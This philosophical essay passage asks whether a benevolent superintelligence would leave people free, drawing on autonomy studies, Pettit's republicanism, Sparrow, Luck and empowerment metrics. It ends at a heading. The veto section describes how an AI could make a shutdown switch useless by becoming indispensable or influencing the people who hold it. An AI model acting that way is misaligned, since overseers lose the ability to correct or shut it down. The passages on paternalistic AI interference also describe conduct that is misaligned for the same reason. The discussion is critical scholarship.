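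### Control in nursing homes

Some of the best-known evidence that control is good for people comes from homes for the elderly. In *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied residents on two floors of a nursing home. The administrator told 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there, and let each of them choose a plant to look after and a night to watch a film. He told the 44 residents on the other floor that the staff were responsible for them. The nurses watered their plants, and the staff chose their film night.

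Three weeks later, 93% of the first group had improved overall, while 71% of the second had become more debilitated. After 18 months, seven of the 47 had died, compared with 13 of the 44, but chance alone would produce a difference in deaths at least that large about one time in eleven. Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so a kinder nurse or livelier neighbours on one floor could have caused part of the effect. And the residents controlled so little that they may have benefited from being told they were in charge, rather than from the control itself.

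In 1976 Richard Schulz separated the effects of control and predictability by arranging for students to visit residents of a retirement home. He divided the residents into four groups of ten. One group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. A second group got the same visits and knew about them in advance, but didn't choose them. A third never knew when a student would come, and the fourth had no visitors. The first two groups did about equally well on measures of health and happiness, and both did better than the other two.

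The visits then ended. In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978), Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to three and a half years. Those who had benefited declined sharply, while the others stayed about the same. This is weak evidence that losing control is worse than never having had it, because the residents had also lost their visitors, and with ten people in a group a few illnesses could change the result.

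Both studies involved frail people in institutions that already decided most things for them. If Schulz's result holds more widely, though, an AI could provide much of the benefit of control by being predictable. The novelist might be just as healthy and cheerful with an AI that told her its plans as with one that took her orders. That would not satisfy her if she wants to decide for herself, but her loss of control would be harder to detect from her health.

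### Money that arrives whatever one does

Economists have studied heirs to find out whether people who can count on help stop trying. In *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen used American tax records to test Andrew Carnegie's opinion that a large inheritance deadens a son's talents and energies. They found that a single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. But families that leave large fortunes differ from others in many ways, so the inheritance may not be the only cause.

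Lotteries are a fairer test because chance decides who gets the money. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish lottery winners cut back modestly on work, earning about one krona less each year for every 100 kronor they won.

A top-up should weaken effort more than a flat gift such as an inheritance or a lottery prize, because it also removes the gain from working. Quebec's welfare system before 1989 was close to a test of this. It paid childless people much more once they turned 30, and reduced the payment as they earned. Among men who had not finished high school, Lemieux and Milligan compared those on either side of that birthday and found that the higher payment lowered employment by roughly three to five percentage points, a real effect but far from a general collapse of effort.

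The novelist's guarantee differs from all of these because it covers what she is working for. A lottery winner may keep his job for companionship or respect, which his prize doesn't provide. A novelist who wants readers and is guaranteed 10,000 of them has lost more of her reason to revise. She may still revise because she loves the book, but studies of earnings can't show how many writers would.

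### Relying on AI

Studies of people who work with AI are closer to the case of a superintelligence, although the AI they use makes mistakes. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs. Those who trusted the AI more to do a task reported thinking less critically about it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The results are self-reported, and people may have been right to trust the AI with easy tasks. Still, the results fit Yudkowsky's suspicion that effort falls as help seems more reliable.

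People who have AI help can also lose skills or learn less. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths called adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may account for some of the drop. In Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one.

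People also hand over decisions about their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It calls a person disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Some people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words with little or no change, and came straight back for the next message, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges.

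Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts them at one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what people did afterwards. But some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back and said they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

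Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a weakness in training AI on short-term approval, or a robust human wish to defer. In either case, a benevolent AI that learns what people want from how pleased they seem might take over more of their decisions than they would, on reflection, choose to give up.

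Most people seem to hand over tasks more readily than aims. Anthropic (2026) summarises a Stanford laboratory's study of aggregated data on Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half of the conversations, people delegated something consequential, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Yet in nearly three-quarters they set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. The novelist could work this way for years, with the AI doing more and more of the writing while she still decided what the book was for.

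Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment would not cover much of what Yudkowsky fears. They say that deference and lost skills are not disempowering in themselves, and compare them to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. If an AI told the novelist the truth, understood her values perfectly, and arranged her life to match them, she would count as empowered under this definition, even if she hadn't made a real decision in years.

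### When the help never fails

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that once a benevolent AI reliably decides better than people do, it becomes irrational for them to decide for themselves and get worse results. So they hand over more and more decisions and lose the skills they no longer use. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court puts an adult under a guardian's care for her own good. Krook offers no data of his own, and his argument assumes that people care mainly about results. The control experiments suggest that many people will accept somewhat worse results in order to decide for themselves, but only up to a limit. The gap between their results and the AI's could exceed that limit. Krook also claims that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. Experiments in which people sell a decision for a few pounds don't refute this, because it is a moral claim.

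People whose helper can fail have a practical reason to keep up their skills. The Polish doctors need to rely on their own eyes when the software is down. If the help can never fail, that reason disappears, and so does the usual objection to losing a skill, because no patient will be worse off. People would then have to find their reason for effort in the work itself. The experiments on control and on bar-pressing rats suggest that work can have this kind of value, but they all took place in a world where self-reliance is often useful, so they can't show how much of that value would survive if self-reliance were never useful.

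Even if the help were infallible, people would also need to know that it was. A doctor who can no longer find an adenoma can't tell whether the machine has missed one. The longer the novelist lets an AI judge her drafts, the less able she is to notice if its taste has drifted from hers. She could keep writing some chapters alone as a check, though they would be slightly worse. But if the AI never went wrong, she would have less reason to bother each year.

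## Can people be free under a power that means them well?

Even if the AI never intervenes in the novelist's life, it still has the power to do so. Political philosophers disagree about whether she is free.

If freedom is non-interference, a person can be free under a power that means her well. In the purest version of this view, which Moen associates with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her. She loses no freedom if somebody merely has the power to prevent her.

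A person under a well-meaning power is not free if freedom is non-domination, the conception that Philip Pettit defends. Philosophers call his theory republican, after the Roman republic. In *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a New York University colloquium, Pettit (2026) explains that the Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on a master's will however much the master allowed. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She is still not free in this sense, because she speaks with the employer's permission.

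In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit gives three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it

- has the capacity to interfere,
- can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
- can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make.

An agent interferes, in Pettit's sense, if it removes an option, replaces it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked rather than unreasonable, and later preferred "uncontrolled". Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions.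 If she made him wait for reasons of her own, even kind ones, she would dominate him.

### The kind master

*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) discusses American slavery and nineteenth-century marriage. Some slave owners and husbands were kind and had no wish to interfere. Their slaves and wives were better off than those of cruel men, but they could do as they liked only while the master or husband remained well disposed. Pettit also compares this position to that of a horse that goes where it pleases while its rider holds the reins.

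The novelist likewise succeeds only because the AI allows it, whether or not she knows it. Pettit thinks that a person in someone else's power is not fully free, even if she learns of that power only afterwards. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects more to subordination than to domination. By subordination he means inferior standing in a relationship between people who are aware of the difference in power. He restricts it to natural persons, so an AI that the novelist had never heard of could dominate her but not subordinate her.

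No law can protect people from every possible interference, so Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to decide how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere. The test applies to the basic liberties, such as speech, association and movement, which everyone can exercise at the same time. It depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid, not on whether they feel afraid, since a timid citizen may fear a neighbour who has no power to interfere with her and a brave slave may not fear his master.

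### Humanity as a pet

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that making the computers friendly would not make this acceptable. One can set out his argument like this:

1. People are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices.
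2. People control a power only if they can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow whoever holds it.
3. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.
4. Therefore, people living under a superintelligence would not be free, however friendly it was.

Sparrow supports the second premise by saying that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". This means that a government must listen to its citizens and justify itself in terms they accept, and that citizens who are not convinced can stop it. He takes the third premise from the writers he criticises, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They want a superintelligence to be friendly because they expect it to defeat any attempt to limit its power.

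An AI might ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes, acting as an executive rather than a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but such an AI would follow people's wishes only because it chose to, and it could stop even after consulting the novelist about every chapter for thirty years.

He also expects people to start behaving like pets. Dogs and cats try to please us so that we will feed them, and people might pander to an AI for fear that it would turn on them. That depends on what the AI is like. If everyone knew that neither flattery nor rudeness could affect how it treated them, they would have no reason to grovel. The comparison also adds a disadvantage unrelated to power, since a dog can't understand or dispute most of its owner's decisions. An AI could explain itself to people and listen to their objections, though Sparrow requires more than that.

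Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider doing it at all. He says that in some circumstances they should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, but the benefits would need to be spectacular. Much longer and healthier lives might well qualify.

### An AI that can never want to harm anyone

Under some proposals, a friendly AI would want to serve people from the start and would never want to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that people are still in the AI's power even if it will never want to harm them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. For people to be free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. He questions whether a machine with such limits would be an agent, and doubts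 that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of what is good for people might be wrong.

His doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people are unable to want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Pettit's theory also allows for such an inner limit. Simpson notes that in a 2008 essay, Pettit accepts a check inside the powerful agent if it is disabling, as a phobia is. A man with a crippling fear of heights can't push his rival off a roof, however much he would like to. An AI with a similar block would have lost some of its power, provided it couldn't cure itself.

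But an AI that could never want to harm the novelist might still burn her manuscript to spare her a cruel review. Pettit counts this kind of paternalism as a clear case of domination, because the interferer acts on its own view of a person's interests and discounts that person's own view. To leave the novelist free, the AI's makers would have to make it unable to override her even for her own good.

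### Should we want God not to exist?

Luck replies to Sparrow by putting God in place of the AI. If we should want to be free, then we shouldn't want anything to dominate us. On that view, if God would dominate us, we should want God not to exist. Many people would find this surprising, including some who don't believe in God but would like to.

The argument uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, because it would know what was best and no irrational influence would stop it from acting accordingly. Luck's argument requires only that God have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI, and it allows that God may never have intervened in the world. He then considers whether each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God. If the AI's goodness doesn't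 prevent it from dominating people, neither does God's. God might consult people before flooding the world, but they could not depose God if they disagreed, and no one could look God in the eye as an equal.

The parallel is close, but it is a problem only for people who want God to exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he doesn't want there to be a God, and a committed republican could say the same. Swinburne's God is also good by nature, whereas an AI would be good only if its makers had succeeded. A person could therefore be glad that a perfectly good God exists and still not want a company to try to build a perfectly good AI. That is a reason to distrust the company, but it doesn't show that God would leave people freer than a friendly AI would.

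Luck himself rejects the unqualified premise that we should want to be free. He describes two futures in which a friendly AI helps people invent technologies that slowly corrupt them, despite its efforts. They become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the AI dominates humanity.

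He concludes that we should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free. People are optimally free if the agent that dominates them gives them as much freedom as possible and interferes only when that is right. It would have to weigh the good it could do against the freedom people would lose. For example, it would leave alone a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but it would stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

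Luck's two futures support a narrower power than this. Attacking other civilisations isn't a basic liberty in Pettit's sense, because people can't exercise it while leaving everyone else free, and republicans already accept laws against murder. The example gives us a reason to want something that can stop people from attacking others, but the novelist isn't attacking anyone. A police force can prevent assaults without the power to choose people's careers.

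Optimal freedom also leaves the AI to decide the hardest question, which is how free people should be. An AI that thinks only happiness matters would think it right to recruit the novelist's readers in secret, and would consider her optimally free. If she disagreed, she would have no way to appeal, because under Luck's definition she is as free as she should be whenever the AI is right.

Luck supports his view by comparing the AI to a parent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would damage the care children receive and the intimacy of family life. She favours whatever way of raising children dominates them least. Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he doesn't claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself. He uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes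 permissible, and it does show that. But parents' power is easier to excuse because it ends when children grow up, and because teachers, relatives and courts can restrain a bad parent in the meantime. Neither reason would apply to an AI that kept its power over adults for their whole lives and that nobody could restrain.

Luck claims that if building a friendly superintelligence turned out to be bad, the loss of freedom to a suitable agent would not be the reason. He doesn't claim that building one would be good, and he isn't confident that it would be a suitable agent.

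### When interference is very unlikely

Carter and Kramer object more directly to Pettit. They think the slave of a kind master is less free to the extent that the master is likely to interfere. Goldwater notes that they concede this makes the slave's unfreedom a contingent matter of fact. If interference is very unlikely, the master's power reduces the slave's freedom very little. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who has overwhelming power over his neighbours but lives alone, gathering food and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates them but denies that he makes them less free.

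Pettit's disagreement with them is easier to see if one splits the probability in two:

P(interference) = P(wants to interfere) × P(succeeds, if it wants to)

The table applies this to the novelist, with invented figures.

| Who might interfere | Chance of wanting to | Chance of succeeding if it wants to | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind master | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
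| An enemy restrained by law | Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A benevolent superintelligence | 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Carter and Kramer look at the last column, where the kind master and the restrained enemy are equally bad and the superintelligence is a thousand times better than either. Pettit looks at the chance that an attempt to interfere would succeed. Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans neglect probability, since republicans want protections that make interference as unlikely as possible *whatever* the powerful agent wants. The law protects the enemy's victim in this way, but someone who relies only on the powerful agent's good nature has no such protection.

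Pettit also argues that a slave can't make himself free by flattering his master. Flattery makes interference less likely, so if freedom depended only on that likelihood, a good flatterer would become freer. A defender of non-interference can reply that the flatterer has lost the option of speaking his mind without being punished. This reply explains what is wrong with most real masters, but an AI that took no notice of flattery or insults would leave people that option.

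Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, distinguishes two reasons why the rival definitions might lead to the same judgements about how free people are. They might describe the same thing, or they might describe different things that usually occur together. In ordinary politics, people with unchecked power tend to use it. A benevolent superintelligence would have total power but almost no inclination to use it against anyone, so people would have to choose between the definitions, which they rarely have to do with human rulers.

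If the novelist wants to be left alone, Carter and Kramer are right that such an AI takes little from her. If she also wants not to need anyone's permission, a tiny probability of interference doesn't give her that. Both wants are reasonable, and arguing over which one to call "freedom" won't settle how much each is worth. But the low figure in the table applies only to an AI that mostly leaves people alone. One that constantly arranged their lives for the better might interfere every day, and the probability objection would then count against it. People who could no longer check the AI's judgement would also have little basis for the figure.

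### Three kind masters

Simpson argues that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense, with or without an AI. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. If they need only agree to interfere, the slave seems to depend on their goodwill just as he would with a single master. But everyone is in this position. The customers in a café could together throw a stranger out, and only their decency stops them. If the law stopped them, the people who enforce the law could gang up on the stranger instead.

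Pettit can't easily say that an unorganised group has no power, because his theory depends on such a group having it. On his account, citizens are free under a state only if together they can resist it, and they mostly haven't organised to do so. So if people who might join together already have power, everyone is dominated by the people around them, and if they don't, the state dominates everyone. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, make a similar objection to a related theory of freedom by Christian List and Laura Valentini.

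Lovett and Pettit answer that groups differ in what they are able to do. Suppose a woman jogs through a park, and any two of her neighbours would together be strong enough to attack her. They can't act as a team unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as where to wait. In a healthy society neither would dare to ask, for fear of being denounced, so they don't dominate her. The white customers of a café in the American South a century ago did dominate a Black customer, because they all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the others would support the demand. Citizens can be ready in this way to resist a government without being ready to persecute a random individual, and the norms that prepare them to resist tend to prevent such persecution.

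This answer works well for strangers in a café but less well for the three masters, who could easily talk to one another. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might have reason to fear the masters before they had the ability to act together. They say that he fears future rather than present domination, but that distinction would hardly comfort him.

Their answer doesn't apply to a superintelligence. The joggers' neighbours lack power because they can't coordinate, but a single AI doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. Several AIs with different aims might restrain one another, as rival neighbours do, but only if they found it hard to coordinate.

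Simpson's own conclusion could help the AI's case much more. Simpson thinks that because we can't escape other people's power, we must be able to be free while relying on their civic virtue, their inner resistance to the temptation to interfere. If a neighbour's good character can be enough for freedom, perhaps an AI's can too. But we rely on our neighbours partly because we have no alternative, and they rely on us in return. An AI would need nothing from the novelist, and humanity could still choose not to create it.

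### What a collective veto would need

Under Pettit's theory, people can be free under a great power if together they can stop it. The usual example is a state. For an AI, the equivalent would be a collective veto, letting humanity overrule it or switch it off.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI could leave such a veto in place and still make it useless. The paper is a single-author theoretical preprint with no sign of peer review. Its calculations rest on contestable assumptions, but its main distinction is useful without them. A veto requires both a working switch and people willing to use it. An AI whose goal is human welfare would defeat that goal by getting rid of humanity, but it could make people less willing to use the switch without hurting anyone, for example by becoming indispensable or by influencing the few officials and engineers in charge of the switch.

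Clark limits the argument to an AI that treats its goal as settled and expects no benefit from correction. An AI would have a reason to preserve the veto if it was unsure of its goal, expected its overseers to catch its mistakes, or considered subjection to unaccountable power a harm to everyone under it. Clark acknowledges that people dispute whether real systems fit this description or ever will.

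To have a real veto, people would therefore need not only a switch but also a way to find out what the AI was doing without relying on its reports. They would also need to be able to manage without it, since nobody would switch off a machine that ran every hospital and water supply. And anyone who objected would need to know that others would back her and how they could act together. Lovett and Pettit think democracies can meet this last condition if power is in many hands, civic groups watch the government, and people remember successful protests. The condition fails where the government frightens people or where they are too comfortable to care. A benevolent AI would not want to frighten people, but it might make them too comfortable to care.

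It also matters who holds the veto. If one laboratory or government holds it, everyone else depends on its goodwill and may have exchanged one master for another. If all of humanity shares it equally, the novelist has about one eight-billionth of the decision. Pettit thinks an equal share in controlling a state can be enough, as long as the people as a whole are disposed to resist the state. Simpson doubts that so small a share gives any individual control. The novelist might want the AI out of her life when nearly everyone else is happy with it, and a collective veto would not help her. She would need her own right to refuse its help, which the majority could not take away.

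None of this would work if the AI could ignore the veto. If it obeyed only because it was well disposed, people would have the veto only by its permission. They wouldn't need its permission if its makers had left it unable to resist being switched off, or to talk people out of switching it off, as a phobia leaves a man unable to act. This seems a better aim than an AI that can't want to harm anyone, because nobody would have to define in advance what is good for people. But Luck's corrupted humanity would have the same veto, and could switch off the AI that was about to stop their attack.

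## Can an AI that foresees the results help without choosing them?

A veto would let people stop an AI whose help they disliked, but it wouldn't show a benevolent AI how to help them in the first place. Some forms of help described so far seemed to leave more up to the novelist than others. If the AI can foresee where each one leads, that difference may disappear.

Suppose the AI is considering three things it could do for her in February. If it arranges the letter from her old teacher, she will finish the novel. If it sends her money, she will spend a year in Lisbon and come home with a book of poems. If it does nothing, she will give up writing in March and train as a vet. One can then argue as follows:

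1. The AI knows what would follow from each of its options, including doing nothing.
2. It has to take one of these options.
3. It takes one in the light of what it knows.
4. Therefore, it chooses how her life turns out.

A human friend can leave the novelist alone without choosing anything for her, because he doesn't know what she will do. The AI does know, so if it leaves her alone, it seems to have picked the vet.

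The weak point is the phrase "in the light of". It could mean only that the AI has the knowledge when it acts, or that the knowledge is its reason for acting. Suppose a referee sees a foul in the last minute of a final and knows that a penalty will decide the championship. He awards it because there was a foul. He has knowingly brought about one team's victory, but he hasn't chosen the champions, provided he would have given the same penalty to the other side. If the AI can help people as he applies the rules, without making the foreseen result its reason, the argument fails. This is harder for the AI than for the referee because the AI cares how people's lives turn out.

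### Middle knowledge

Theologians have argued about a similar problem since the sixteenth century, when the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to reconcile God's control of history with human free will. Molina held that God knows what each person would freely do in any situation. He called this "middle knowledge" because it lies between God's knowledge of what is possible and his knowledge of what will happen. In Molina's account, God uses this knowledge before creating anything to decide which situations to bring about. History then goes as God planned, although people make their own choices.

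The philosopher Thomas Flint defends this view in *Divine Providence: The Molinist Account* (1998). On his account, God does not decide what a person would freely do in a given situation and has to work within those facts. If there is no situation in which the novelist would freely finish her book, even an omnipotent God can't arrange for her to finish it freely. The AI would face the same limit. It picks one of the lives she might lead, but her character determines which lives are available. This limit matters less as the AI's options increase. If it can arrange only one letter, the result depends heavily on what she is like, but if it can choose among a billion letters and chance meetings, it can probably find one that leads wherever it wants.

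William Hasker rejects middle knowledge. In *God, Time, and Knowledge* (1989), he argues that if a choice is really free, nothing could make it true beforehand that a person would choose one way rather than the other, so there is nothing for God to know. He has also complained that a God with middle knowledge would manipulate people, since God would always know how to get the response he wanted. In Hasker's view, God takes risks with free people and responds to what they do.

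Hasker's doubt about whether such facts exist doesn't help the novelist much, because the AI forecasts her from her brain and her habits, which certainly exist. If they make it only 99% likely that the letter will work, the AI takes a small risk and can try something else if the letter fails. Hasker's complaint about manipulation applies to the AI as well as to God. But unlike Molina's God, the AI didn't create the world. People were already living their lives when it arrived, so it can at least try to leave those lives alone.

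### Keeping the forecast out of the decision

Many moral philosophers distinguish what a person intends from what she foresees. A doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for his pain may foresee that it will shorten his life without intending his death. Suppose the AI cures the novelist's arthritis, foreseeing that she will take up gardening and abandon her book. It would have cured her even if the cure had made her write more, so the loss of the book is a side effect. People seem to make this distinction too, since foresight alone made no reliable difference to how participants rated the killers in Murray and Lombrozo's stories.

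But a benevolent AI aims at her whole life going well. If it adds up everything good and bad in each life she could have and picks the highest total, it counts both the gardening and the book. Everything that matters to her then helps decide what the AI does, so none of it is a side effect. The distinction can help only an AI that leaves some consequences out of its reasons.

An AI could avoid choosing the results by forecasting them in less detail. In *Free to Optimize*, the defender of the accounting view points out that the other side would have accepted the $250 from an AI that had forecast the man's year less closely. An AI might know that three in ten first novels get finished, and that a grant would raise this to four, without finding out which four. It could then give the grant without choosing anyone's book. But the grant might also allow one of the writers to drink himself to death,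 and the AI wouldn't know. We might call that negligent, as we would if a doctor refused to look at an X-ray for fear of learning too much.

The AI may not need to be ignorant, though. Judges can often disregard evidence they have heard when they have to. The forecast matters only if it changes the AI's decision. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) suggest in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI might be said to pre-empt people's agency merely by being able to predict their choices with, for example, more than 30% accuracy. This seems much too strict, because a waiter who knows his regular customers can predict their orders more accurately than that without choosing for them.

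The AI could also list several acceptable ways to help the novelist and let a device it can't predict pick one. When it decided to use the device, it wouldn't know which life she would have. However, it would still have chosen the list and the odds. Whether her teacher writes would depend on a lottery instead of the AI's plan, but it still wouldn't depend on her.

A better solution is for the AI to bind itself to a rule chosen without regard to particular people. It might look at how writers in general get on, then announce that anyone who has finished a first chapter can have three years' income. The novelist has only notes, so she gets nothing, and the AI lets this happen although it foresees that she will become a vet. It has not chosen that result for her, any more than the referee chose the champions, because it would have applied the same rule even if it had foreseen that the money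 would win her a Nobel Prize.

For this to work, the rule must be general in substance as well as in form. A rule that sent an encouraging letter to every left-handed writer born in Hull on the fourth of May might have been written for one woman. And if the AI compared rules by working out every individual's life under each one, it would be choosing everybody's life at once. It would have to choose the rule using general facts, and people could trust the result more if it published those facts with the rule.

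The AI did let the novelist fail when it could have helped, as someone who accepts the original argument may object, and perhaps it deserves blame. But a mother who sees that her grown-up son is about to marry badly, and says nothing because it is his decision, hasn't steered him into the marriage. In the same way, the AI can foresee a result without choosing it, but this means sometimes doing what it knows is worse for a particular person.

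### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* proposes a solution of this kind, a world with better rules that are stable and easy to understand. Theologians distinguish general providence, by which God maintains the natural order for everyone, from special providence, by which he intervenes in particular lives. Yudkowsky's AI would provide only general providence. One commenter on the essay thought the AI should deal with the worst problems, such as illness, accidental death and asteroids, and then let people have fun.

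Yudkowsky's model is *stare decisis*, the legal practice of following precedent. He says he once took it for simple respect for the past, which made no sense to him, since later judges presumably know more than earlier ones and no engineer has to copy a predecessor's bridge. He was shocked to learn that the usual reason for it is predictability. On this view, a judge sometimes has to decide a case less well than she could so that everyone else can rely on the rule.

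Another advantage, which a commenter mentioned, is that judges who know their decision will bind later courts have a reason to look for a good rule instead of favouring the party they find more sympathetic. A careless driver who hits a man who was doing nothing wrong has to pay, even if the driver is likeable and the man is unpleasant. This advantage may matter more for an AI than predictability does, because it keeps the AI from fitting the rule to the person.

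Another commenter thought the law had simply chosen to be consistent and repeat its mistakes forever rather than be inconsistent and correct them. Real courts sometimes overrule themselves. An AI could do something similar by revising its rules at fixed intervals and giving people several years' notice, though people living under a bad rule would still have to wait.

The objection that good rules would be too complex is harder to answer. In the commenters' argument about tax, one claimed that an ideal tax code would fit on about a page, with a list of rates and a few deductions. Another replied that a single popular American tax credit takes several pages, that a code has to define income, and that courts and regulators have to settle whatever the statute leaves out. The rules of an improved world could run into the same problem. "Nobody dies by accident" is short, but it doesn't settle whether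 a mountaineer who ignores a storm warning and falls has had an accident. If the AI decides such cases one at a time, people will again have to guess what it thinks of them.

A rule can be easy to predict even if it would be hard to write down. One commenter on the essay points out that we can predict a judge's decisions by thinking through the case as she would, so they can seem simpler to us than the equations of electromagnetism, although a mathematician would call the equations far simpler. The rules of a better world might therefore resemble good manners more than physics. But this depends on whoever applies the rules thinking as people do, and the commenter accepts that beings much cleverer than us would be harder to predict this way. An AI could at least test its rules before adopting them, by describing several thousand cases to ordinary people and checking whether they could predict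 the outcomes.

An AI that chooses the rules may still be steering people. One commenter wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [Friendly AI] dreams up". Another thought the AI would still determine what people did unless it made the world so simple that they could steer it better than the AI could.

The second of these commenters asks for too much. A chess engine could beat both players in a club match, but the players still decide the result if the engine stays out of it. The first has a stronger point. If nobody loses a year's work to illness, people will write more novels, and the AI will have known this when it chose the rule. It has steered the number of novels without directing any particular novelist. Governments do the same when they raise the school leaving age. But voters can remove a government, and stable rules don't give people that kind of control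 over an AI.

### Measuring influence in bits

An AI that wanted its rules to leave people in charge of their lives would need some way to tell whether they did. One possible measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. In the version that counts later states of the world, the formula is

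empowerment = max I(A; S′)

where A is the person's action, S′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, meaning the number of bits by which learning the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways she could distribute her choices among the actions. Empowerment therefore measures how much she *could* influence, whatever she actually does.

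Suppose the novelist can either polish her draft or leave it rough. If she polishes it, the book will have 12,000 readers, and if she doesn't, it will have 3,000. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to do either has one bit of uncertainty about the number of readers, and none after learning what she did. No other probabilities for her two choices would give a larger reduction in uncertainty, so her empowerment is 1 bit. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results, which here is log₂ 2 = 1.

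Now suppose the AI ensures that 12,000 people read her work whichever draft she publishes. The observer knows the number before learning what she did, so learning it doesn't reduce any uncertainty, and her empowerment is 0 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) likewise gives a value of zero when every action leads to the same next state. She still has the same two actions, but they no longer affect how many people read her work.

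Drawing lots can help. If the AI tosses a fair coin to decide whether to make up a rough draft's shortfall in readers, her empowerment is log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. Polishing the draft then makes a difference again, but half the time a rough draft will have only its 3,000 readers.

Someone has to decide which differences between results count. The AI reduced the novelist's empowerment to zero only when the later state is her number of readers. If the later state includes the text of the book, she has 1 bit again, because the two drafts are different books. Empowerment also doesn't measure how large a difference is, so she would have 1 bit even if polishing the draft gained her only one reader. Dividing the change in a man's wealth by the change in his earnings does take size into account, but this works only for things that can be counted, as money can.

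Empowerment can also be high when a person can't get anything she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give people wide influence over things that are irrelevant to all their goals. For example, the novelist has about 10 bits of empowerment if she can only choose among a thousand cover colours, but 1 bit if she can only choose whether to publish.

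Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This doesn't solve the problem, because if an AI secretly gave a tragedy to everyone who tried to get a comedy, and vice versa, the observer could still work out what each person had wanted, although none of them got it. A person who can reliably reach many different goals must have some empowerment, but having empowerment doesn't guarantee that she can reach any of them. In simulations of small random worlds, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The researchers don't claim that any of these measures would be a safe goal for an AI.

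### Training an AI to leave people choices

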